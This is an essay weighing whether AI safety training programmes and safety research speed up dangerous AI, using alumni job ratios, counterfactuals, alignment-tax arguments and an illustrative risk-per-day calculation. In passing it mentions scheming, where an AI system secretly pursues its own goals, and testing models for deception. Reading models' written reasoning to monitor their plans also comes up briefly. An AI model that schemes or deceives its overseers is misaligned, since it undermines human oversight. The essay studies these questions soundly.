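Even if everyone agreed on the classification, they would still have to weigh the harm one capabilities researcher does against the good one safety researcher does. A commenter defending MATS imagined a world with 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, the latter close to the safety field's real size in 2025. If MATS sent 500 people into each kind of work, the ratio of capabilities to safety researchers would fall from 10:1 to 7:1 (10,500 to 1,500). The commenter considered an even split very pessimistic, but still saw the lower ratio as a clear improvement.

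The ratio matters if safety researchers are in a race to finish before somebody builds a dangerous system. Suppose building one takes 100,000 researcher-years and making it safe takes 12,000. Before MATS sends anyone, the dangerous system arrives in 10 years and the safety work takes 12. Afterwards, the system arrives in about 9.5 years, but the safety work takes only 8. This outcome is much better because the safety work finishes first, even though the system arrives half a year sooner.

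But if the safety work takes 20,000 researcher-years, it finishes after 13 years instead of 20, which is still too late, and the dangerous system arrives half a year sooner. The programme also does harm if governments need a full ten years to agree on rules and extra researchers can't speed that up, because the system then arrives half a year before the rules are agreed.

The ratio can also improve when almost everyone goes into capabilities. If MATS sent 900 of its 1,000 people into capabilities and only 100 into safety, the ratio would be 10,900 to 1,100, or 9.9:1, which by the commenter's measure would be slightly better than having no programme.

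A more direct method is to estimate how many safety researchers it takes to make up for one capabilities researcher. Kidd's 2023 estimate was that one safety researcher made up for five to ten capabilities researchers. The commenter who gave the 8:1 figure now thought that the number was probably closer to 100, although 10 wasn't a crazy estimate. Someone who is more worried about speed might hold the opposite view, that one capabilities researcher cancels out ten safety researchers. If w is the number of safety researchers whom one capabilities researcher cancels out, then for every eight people in safety and one in capabilities

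Net benefit = 8 − w

measured in safety researchers. The last column shows what share of the people in either kind of job must work on safety for a programme to break even, which is w ÷ (1 + w).

| Safety researchers cancelled out by one capabilities researcher (w) | Net benefit at 8:1 | Share needed in safety |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7.99 | 1% |
| 0.1 | 7.9 | 9% |
| 1 | 7 | 50% |
| 8 | 0 | 89% |
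| 10 | −2 | 91% |

On the commenter's view, MATS could send 99 people into capabilities for each one it sent into safety without doing net harm. On the opposite view, each capabilities researcher cancels out ten safety researchers, so MATS needs a ratio of at least 10:1 in favor of safety to break even. The estimates for all 446 alumni give about 357 safety researchers and 45 capabilities researchers. That ratio is about 8:1, which on the opposite view is a net loss of about 93 safety researchers. The 56:1 ratio from the 2024 survey would be a clear net benefit even on that view, so whether MATS does net harm on that view depends on which ratio is more accurate.

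The commenter's estimate is for a median researcher, but the alumni who worry people most aren't median. Kidd's 2023 figure rested partly on the view that most capabilities research was pointless, but two of the three alumni on the 2024 list worked on pretraining at a leading company. The 8:1 ratio may also give a productive safety team leader the same weight as a safety researcher who has yet to finish a project. A value of w between 0.1 and 1 seems more reasonable to me than the commenter's 0.01, and the comparison would still strongly favor MATS.

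The company would also have hired someone else if the alumnus had not taken the pretraining job. If the runner-up was nearly as good, the alumnus added only the difference between them. The same applies to safety jobs, so this affects estimates of both the harm and the benefit of the training.

### What would they have done otherwise?

The calculation so far assumes that alumni would have done neither safety nor capabilities work without MATS, but MATS is responsible only for the difference it made. Suppose that of 90 alumni, 80 end up in safety and 10 in capabilities, a ratio of 8:1. The table adds two hypothetical scenarios for what the same people would have done without the programme.

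| | Safety | Capabilities | Other work |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the programme | 80 | 10 | 0 |
| Without it, version A | 40 | 25 | 25 |
| Without it, version B | 76 | 2 | 12 |

In version A, the programme added 40 people to safety and took 15 away from capabilities, which is good for any value of w that treats capabilities work as harmful. In version B, it added 4 people to safety and 8 to capabilities. If one capabilities researcher cancels out one safety researcher, version B is a net loss, even though the alumni have the same jobs as in version A.

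Kidd's claim that most participants would have worked in AI anyway points towards version A. A few individual stories fit it too. One alumnus told MATS that they might have become a better engineer if they had stayed in their previous machine learning job. Other stories are harder to classify. Neel Nanda, who now does interpretability research at Google DeepMind, told Bergal that he had expected to go into finance and nearly accepted a job at the trading firm Jane Street. Field-building brought him into AI from outside, so whether it was beneficial in his case depends on whether his research does more for safety than for capabilities. Another MATS alumnus said they probably wouldn't have gone into technical research without the programme, and was less than 70% sure that doing so was a good thing.

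Job data also cover only one point in time. The 29% who were doing independent research in 2024 often depended on short grants, and one respondent who had been applying for safety jobs for years found such grants too stressful. People in that position may eventually take whatever job in AI they can get. If a programme trains more people than safety organisations can hire, its first survey could therefore show better results than one taken five years later.

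### Did field-building create the leading AI companies?

Counting how many people go into capabilities work misses the effect of the rare person who starts a company. A commenter on Bergal's post argued that efforts to bring people into work on existential risk had, loosely speaking, led to the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. The commenter wrote that field-building has probably been strongly net negative if those companies are included, but that it wasn't clear they should be.

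The AI safety community has links of varying strength to DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. DeepMind's founders met Peter Thiel, an early investor, through a Singularity Institute conference. Open Philanthropy, Bergal's employer under its old name, gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. The link to Anthropic is the closest, because former OpenAI staff founded it in 2021 with safety as a stated aim, and Jaan Tallinn, a long-standing donor to safety research, led its first funding round. The companies might still have existed without these links. DeepMind's founders might have found another investor, and OpenAI had wealthy backers before it received the grant.

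Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, replied that anyone who blames field-building for the companies must also credit it with everything else that came out of the same movement. Its members have a long public record of worrying about these problems for altruistic reasons, and people now ask them what to do about AI. He thought this might outweigh the harm from faster progress, but he also found it quite plausible that the overall effect had been negative.

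Bergal agreed with much of this. She thought that without the movement, the world would have faced the same risks more blindly, and that slower progress wouldn't have given people much time for useful preparation. She added that field-building will probably speed up AI much less than it did in the past, because so much money and talent now go into AI for other reasons.

Her point about the future is stronger than her judgement of the past. Few investors backed general AI in 2010, so an introduction to one could matter a great deal, whereas a new company today would compete with several very rich ones. Her judgement of the past depends on imagining a world without the movement, and her team gave away more than $150 million in 2025 on the assumption that field-building is good. Researchers at Google published the transformer in 2017, so powerful language models would probably have arrived without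 the movement too, but nobody can say confidently how much later.

Habryka's main complaint was about the differences between programmes. He thought some field-building was predictably very good for the world and some predictably very bad. His rough test was whether a programme mostly sends people to places that reward them for building more powerful AI or gaining power themselves, or to places where their main incentive is to help others understand the situation accurately. The result depends more on the employer than on the job, so a MATS alumnus on an alignment team at Anthropic, who counts as a success in the 8:1 ratio, might count against MATS here.

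So far, the organisations that alumni have told MATS they founded mostly work on safety, including Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, and Timaeus, which studies how models develop during training. But one alumnus who founded a successful capabilities company could outweigh dozens of ordinary safety careers, and a ratio based on headcount would barely change.

### Should a newcomer take a capabilities job?

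A newcomer with an offer from a pretraining team can make a decent case for accepting it. They can argue that a junior employee adds little to a large team, that the company would fill the job anyway, and that they would learn how companies build the most advanced models and then use that knowledge in safety work. One MATS alumnus who was about to join a safety team at Anthropic gave similar reasons, including engineering experience at a leading company, career capital and savings.

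The case for taking a capabilities job and leaving later gets weaker the longer the newcomer stays, because the plan requires them to leave when the job is going best. People who learn a lot get promoted, and senior staff are harder to replace. They also get used to the salary and make friends with their colleagues, who mostly think the work is good.

Five years of preparation would also use up most of the time left if Kidd's middle estimate of 2033 for artificial general intelligence is right. And many people don't need the preparation. Bergal has often seen people, including some university students, start useful work within a year of getting involved. Nanda spent a year on three safety internships before Anthropic hired him. He thought one of them had almost no direct impact, but by the end of the year he had a much better idea of what a career in safety would involve.

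Access to the best models is a better reason to join a leading company, but how strong a reason depends on the research. Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that people outside the companies do excellent interpretability work on models that anyone can download, because today's second-tier models are about as good as the best ones used to be. He thought research on supervising models more capable than their supervisors needed new, stronger models more. That is a reason to join a company's safety team, but hardly its pretraining team.

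Experienced people disagree about capabilities jobs, as did the experts whose 11 anonymous answers 80,000 Hours published on the question. The commenter who doubted that OpenAI had any genuine safety roles accepted that a strategic person might do more for safety there than anywhere else, but thought such people wouldn't need a careers organisation to tell them about OpenAI. Newcomers are seldom in that position, because they don't yet know which projects are dangerous and have little influence over what the company does.

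If a newcomer can get a safety job that teaches similar skills, they should usually take it over a capabilities job. If they can't, a capabilities job on a narrow product is less worrying than one on pretraining, because fewer people can use the results to build more powerful models. Anyone who takes a capabilities job to prepare for safety work should set a leaving date before they start, and give it to a friend outside the company who will remind them.

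## Is the risk large enough to justify the caution?

Unlike someone who takes a pretraining job, most newcomers would advance capabilities only by accident and only slightly. Safety researchers disagree about how much that matters. Some want their colleagues to avoid advancing capabilities even as a side effect. Others think such effects are too small to worry about, or even good for safety.

### Capabilities work is already crowded

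Hendrycks and Mazeika advise researchers to choose problems by importance, neglectedness and tractability. One more researcher makes a bigger difference on a neglected problem than on a crowded one. Capabilities research is extremely crowded, so they see little reason for safety researchers to add to it. But if one more contribution to capabilities makes so little difference, an accidental one will usually do little harm.

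### What one newcomer adds

Christiano expects safety researchers to account for only a small part of capabilities progress, and a single newcomer accounts for far less. One forum participant guessed that a bright doctoral student dropping out of AI research would change the arrival date of artificial general intelligence by "about zero". Another replied that most people's expected effect on any large problem, including alignment, is about zero. A newcomer's small expected harm is therefore negligible only if their expected benefit is larger.

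Conjecture's *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023) disputes that someone else would soon have made the same advance. Few researchers work at the cutting edge, and before ChatGPT they were under little commercial pressure, so an idea that looks obvious in hindsight might have gone undiscovered for years. This argument fits 2017 better than 2026, when several very rich companies are competing for customers.

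Conjecture also argues that progress is roughly exponential in its early stages, so a small early advance has large effects later. This is only partly right. Suppose capabilities double every year on some scale, and a new result raises them by 1% today. Ordinary growth would have produced the same gain in about five days, so every later level of capability, including the level at which AI becomes dangerous, arrives about five days early. The difference in capabilities keeps growing, but the time gained stays at five days unless the result also makes later research faster, for instance by attracting investors, as ChatGPT did.

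Conjecture's last argument is that small accelerations add up if every alignment researcher excuses them. The benefits of the same projects add up too, so this doesn't show that the total is bad. But it does show a problem with the defense that others would have done the same work anyway. Suppose three safety groups are about to discover the same method, a month apart, and nobody else would discover it for two years. Each group can truthfully say that holding back alone would delay the method by at most a month, even though all three holding back would delay it by about two years.

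### Safety methods that make AI more useful

The alignment tax is the extra cost of building an aligned AI system instead of an unaligned one. In 2024 the technology company AE Studio argued in *The case for a negative alignment tax* that this tax could be negative, meaning that the features that make a system aligned would also make it more capable. Companies would then have to adopt those features to stay competitive, whether or not they cared about safety. *Alignment can be the clean energy of AI* makes a similar case to policymakers and investors who expect safety to mean compliance costs and lost market share.

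RLHF is AE Studio's main example, since every leading company adopted it and it made models both less toxic and more useful. *The case for a negative alignment tax* quotes a 2022 paper in which Anthropic reported that such training improved its large models' capabilities but reduced those of models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters. Newcomers often can't afford to train anything larger, so a method that seems to have no capabilities externality on their small models might have one on a large model.

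Commenters raised two good objections. One pointed out that people reward chatbots for being both helpful and harmless. A model rewarded only for helpfulness would probably be at least as capable, so training for harmlessness may still reduce capability. Another wrote that alignment work could make AI more useful on average and still leave safe, very powerful AI harder to build than the dangerous kind. AE Studio accepted the second point and said it wasn't celebrating every capabilities gain from alignment research.

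A negative tax also makes a safety researcher's contribution less necessary, because if a method is so profitable that every company has to adopt it, companies have a strong reason to invent it themselves. The strongest argument for a safety researcher developing it first is that a company working alone would have kept the useful part without the safety part.

Conjecture also rejects Christiano's warning that keeping useful methods private would hide what AI can do and make later progress more abrupt. It answers that people have to discover hidden abilities before they can use them up. Its example is chain-of-thought prompting, in which a user asks a model to reason in writing before it answers. For a few years, only a small circle of people around the game AI Dungeon knew the trick. Once it became widely known, companies trained models to reason this way, which made them much more capable.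 Conjecture thinks the delay slowed progress considerably. However, safety researchers now read the written reasoning to check what models are planning, and the delay held up that work too.

### Safety research inside the leading companies

Some critics think safety researchers do more harm than good by working at Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI. They argue that engineers at these companies make models more complex faster than a safety team can learn to control them, and that the companies soon put whatever the team discovers into a product. Managers can also move safety researchers to other work, and having a safety team helps a company recruit idealistic people and reassure politicians.

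Transformer found some support for this. A former OpenAI employee described an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who reviewed papers before publication. Most of their comments were about how a paper would look rather than whether it was right, and researchers avoided projects that they didn't expect to pass review. Access to the best models is a common reason for joining, but some employees told Transformer that they had little more access than academics do. These sources are anonymous, but people with such complaints often can't speak openly.

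Defenders of these jobs say that safety researchers can influence their colleagues over lunch, keep track of what the company is doing and report serious wrongdoing. Critics reply that companies restrict sensitive information to senior staff, that a whistleblower usually gets only one chance, and that there may be no single moment when the danger becomes obvious. 80,000 Hours has considered such criticism and still thinks that a safety job at one of these companies can be the best choice for some people.

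One forum participant imagined that the most worried fifth of capabilities researchers left to work on alignment. He guessed that this would slow progress by only 5 to 10%, and that the people who stayed would take safety much less seriously. The same thing could happen if safety researchers left.

Safety researchers who leave a company can also still speed up AI development. If they publish a method from a university group, every company can use it, whereas a company's safety team might have kept it internal. The critics have a stronger argument when they say that most safety work at the companies won't help with much more capable systems. If they're right, that work has little benefit to outweigh the harm of speeding up the companies' products.

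### A test in days

One simple test makes these disagreements easier to compare. A project is worth doing if

Risk removed > days of acceleration × risk added per day

Risk here is the probability of a catastrophe, in percentage points. Days of acceleration are how many days sooner dangerous AI arrives because of the project, after accounting for what others would have done without it.

The risk added per day is the hardest to estimate. One safety researcher argued that a well-timed two-year pause would cut the risk of AI seizing power by a half, or perhaps a third. He was answering a sceptic who put the risk at 4% and doubted that a one-year pause would help much. Halving a 4% risk over two years removes about 0.003 percentage points per day, and halving a 30% risk removes about 0.02. Both figures are probably too high for an ordinary day now, because researchers would learn more from a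 pause once they had nearly dangerous systems to study.

Suppose, for illustration, that each day adds 0.002 percentage points of risk and that 10,000 safety projects together remove 2 points, an average of 0.0002 each. Suppose also that a typical newcomer's project brings dangerous AI forward by 0.01 days, or about 14 minutes. The table uses these invented figures and others, and gives risk in millionths of a percentage point.

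| Case | Risk removed | Days of acceleration | Risk added per day | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical project | 200 | 0.01 | 2,000 | +180 |
| Project that doesn't help safety | 0 | 0.01 | 2,000 | −20 |
| Method that companies widely adopt | 200 | 1 | 2,000 | −1,800 |
| Widely adopted method that helps safety a lot | 5,000 | 1 | 2,000 | +3,000 |
| Typical project, with each day ten times as dangerous | 200 | 0.01 | 20,000 | 0 |
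| Widely adopted method, if an earlier date adds no risk | 200 | 1 | 0 | +200 |

Under the starting assumptions, the average project could bring dangerous AI forward by up to 2.4 hours and still be worth doing. Most newcomers' projects would easily be worth doing if they helped safety at all. The few that produce a widely useful method could do much more harm than good, unless they also help safety an unusual amount. Christiano believes RLHF did, but his critics doubt it.

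People may disagree about how much risk is added per day, and even about whether the figure is positive. Advanced AI might cure diseases, so delaying it could lead to more deaths. One forum participant, counting only people alive today, thought a year's delay was worthwhile only if it lowered the risk of catastrophe by at least one percentage point. By that standard, a two-year delay that cut the risk from 4% to 2% would barely be worthwhile, and in that case a small acceleration would do no net harm. Anyone who also cares about future generations would accept a much longer delay for the same reduction in risk.

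*How would you estimate the value of delaying AGI by 1 day* puts a dollar value on delay without assuming that it lowers the risk. If there is a 10% chance that artificial general intelligence kills all of roughly 10 billion people, delaying it by a day gives them an expected billion extra days of life. Charities can save life at about $0.50 per day, so the delay is worth about $500 million. At that rate, the 14 minutes by which the typical project speeds up AGI would cost about $5 million. But the project also lowers the risk by 0.0002 percentage points, which would be worth about $200 million, since the charity figures imply about 20,000 days per life saved.

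Nate Soares objects to a looser version of the test, in which a project is good if it advances alignment more than capabilities. In *A note about differential technological development*, he imagines that alignment needs 1,000 person-years of research. Many people can share 900 of them and finish within a few years. The other 100 consist of four problems that each take 25 years, however many people work on them. If dangerous AI is 26 years away, a project that brings it forward by two years is fatal even if it completes all 900 shareable person-years, because it leaves only 24 years for problems that need 25.

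In his example, the first year of acceleration does no harm, but one more day causes a disaster. Nobody knows where that threshold is, so the test has to use an average. Suppose alignment could be finished anywhere from ten years before dangerous AI arrives to ten years after, with every date equally likely, and that finishing late always leads to catastrophe. One day of acceleration would then have about a 1 in 7,300 chance of making alignment late. That adds about 0.014 percentage points of risk, seven times the starting estimate, and the typical project would still have a net benefit of about 60.

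Soares's argument mostly lowers the estimated benefit of a project. If the slow theoretical problems determine when alignment is finished, work that can be divided among many people, such as testing existing models, removes much less risk than it seems to. He is therefore more willing to accept theoretical work that might advance capabilities, provided that researchers don't publish large advances. One commenter replied that engineering can speed up dramatically when many people work on it, as it has in wartime. Another answered that alignment isn't an engineering problem yet, because nobody knows even in principle how to do it.

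### What caution costs

When someone abandons a good project out of caution, the risk it would have reduced remains. In the table, stopping one harmful, widely adopted method does as much good as ten typical projects. Stopping a project that is merely useless for safety does so little good that wrongly stopping one typical project would cancel out the benefit of nine such stops. Reviewers should therefore look for the rare project with a large externality and let projects with small ones proceed.

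Newcomers can also be too cautious to learn. One forum participant described constantly having ideas for improving AI while studying machine learning. Most failed or turned out not to be new, but trying them taught him a lot. Someone who avoided every such idea would understand AI less well and might overestimate how close it was to becoming dangerous. Another participant, who was more worried about capabilities research, agreed that people should try out their ideas and simply not publish the rare one that works too well. (Secrecy has its own costs for newcomers.)

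Newcomers may also be deferring to a taboo that most of the field doesn't support. AE Studio surveyed over 100 alignment researchers who had received grants, with results reported in *The case for a negative alignment tax*. About 70% disagreed that researchers should avoid alignment work that might also advance capabilities, and about 65% disagreed that the two goals are mutually exclusive. Respondents considerably overestimated their colleagues' hostility to capabilities work. A newcomer who judges the field's opinion by its loudest warnings could make the same mistake. Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend avoiding capabilities externalities, but they also warn against treating safety and capabilities researchers as opposing sides. They would like the two groups to collaborate, as security engineers do with other software engineers.

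If newcomers have to consult trusted insiders about what is safe to study, the field can become harder to enter and its range of topics can narrow. Transformer describes a community that is already insular. Many of its members live and socialise together in a few cities and rely on the same few donors. An independent researcher hiring for a new team said that taking someone he already knows is much easier than vetting a stranger. Even people who work on alignment professionally have to earn the trust of existing members before they can join the AI Alignment Forum.

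According to Transformer, AI safety research clusters around a few popular topics, and people outside the community distrust it. Academics who study language processing complain that newcomers to interpretability ignore mainstream research and rediscover existing methods. A group of researchers warned that studies of scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues its own goals, could repeat the mistakes of people who tried to teach apes language 50 years ago. Those earlier researchers wanted the apes to succeed and read too much into their behavior.

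Transformer attributes this insularity mainly to speed, money and friendship, so caution about capabilities is at most one cause. But a rule that only insiders can judge a project would make the insularity worse. The academics who complain about rediscovered methods would be good people to ask whether a new method is already known, and asking them would also bring in outside criticism.

### When AI systems do the research

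AI agents can already do some research, as Chen and colleagues showed in their search for safer training methods. If agents take over much of the work, all the numbers in the test could change.

A newcomer's accidental discovery would speed up AI less, because AI agents would probably make it soon anyway. But each day of acceleration could be more dangerous, because companies could make far more progress in a day while governments worked at their usual speed. Suppose a typical project causes a tenth as much acceleration as before, and each day is ten times as dangerous. The project then adds as much risk as before. But if agents would also have done nine tenths of its safety work, the risk it removes falls from 200 to 20, which only equals the risk it adds.

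The most important question is therefore whether newcomers can still contribute something to safety that AI systems can't. In a 2026 forum discussion, one commenter guessed that perhaps half of people starting in AI safety over the following year would never catch up with AI systems' research ability. Others replied that newcomers would use the same systems to improve their work, and that many newcomers would do more good in policy or communication than in research. People might also stay useful for longer in areas where feedback is hard to get, since somebody still has to work out what would count as evidence that a model is honest.

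Tools that automate research deserve more caution than most projects, because they can speed up all the research that follows. If a tool made all AI research 0.1% faster and dangerous AI was seven years away, it would bring the date forward by about two and a half days. With one year left, it would bring the date forward by about nine hours. On the starting assumptions, two and a half days would add about 25 times as much risk as a typical safety project removes. Few newcomers could build a tool with that much effect on companies that already have their own agents. But anyone who plans to release a general research agent should first ask whether a version limited to safety tasks would be enough.
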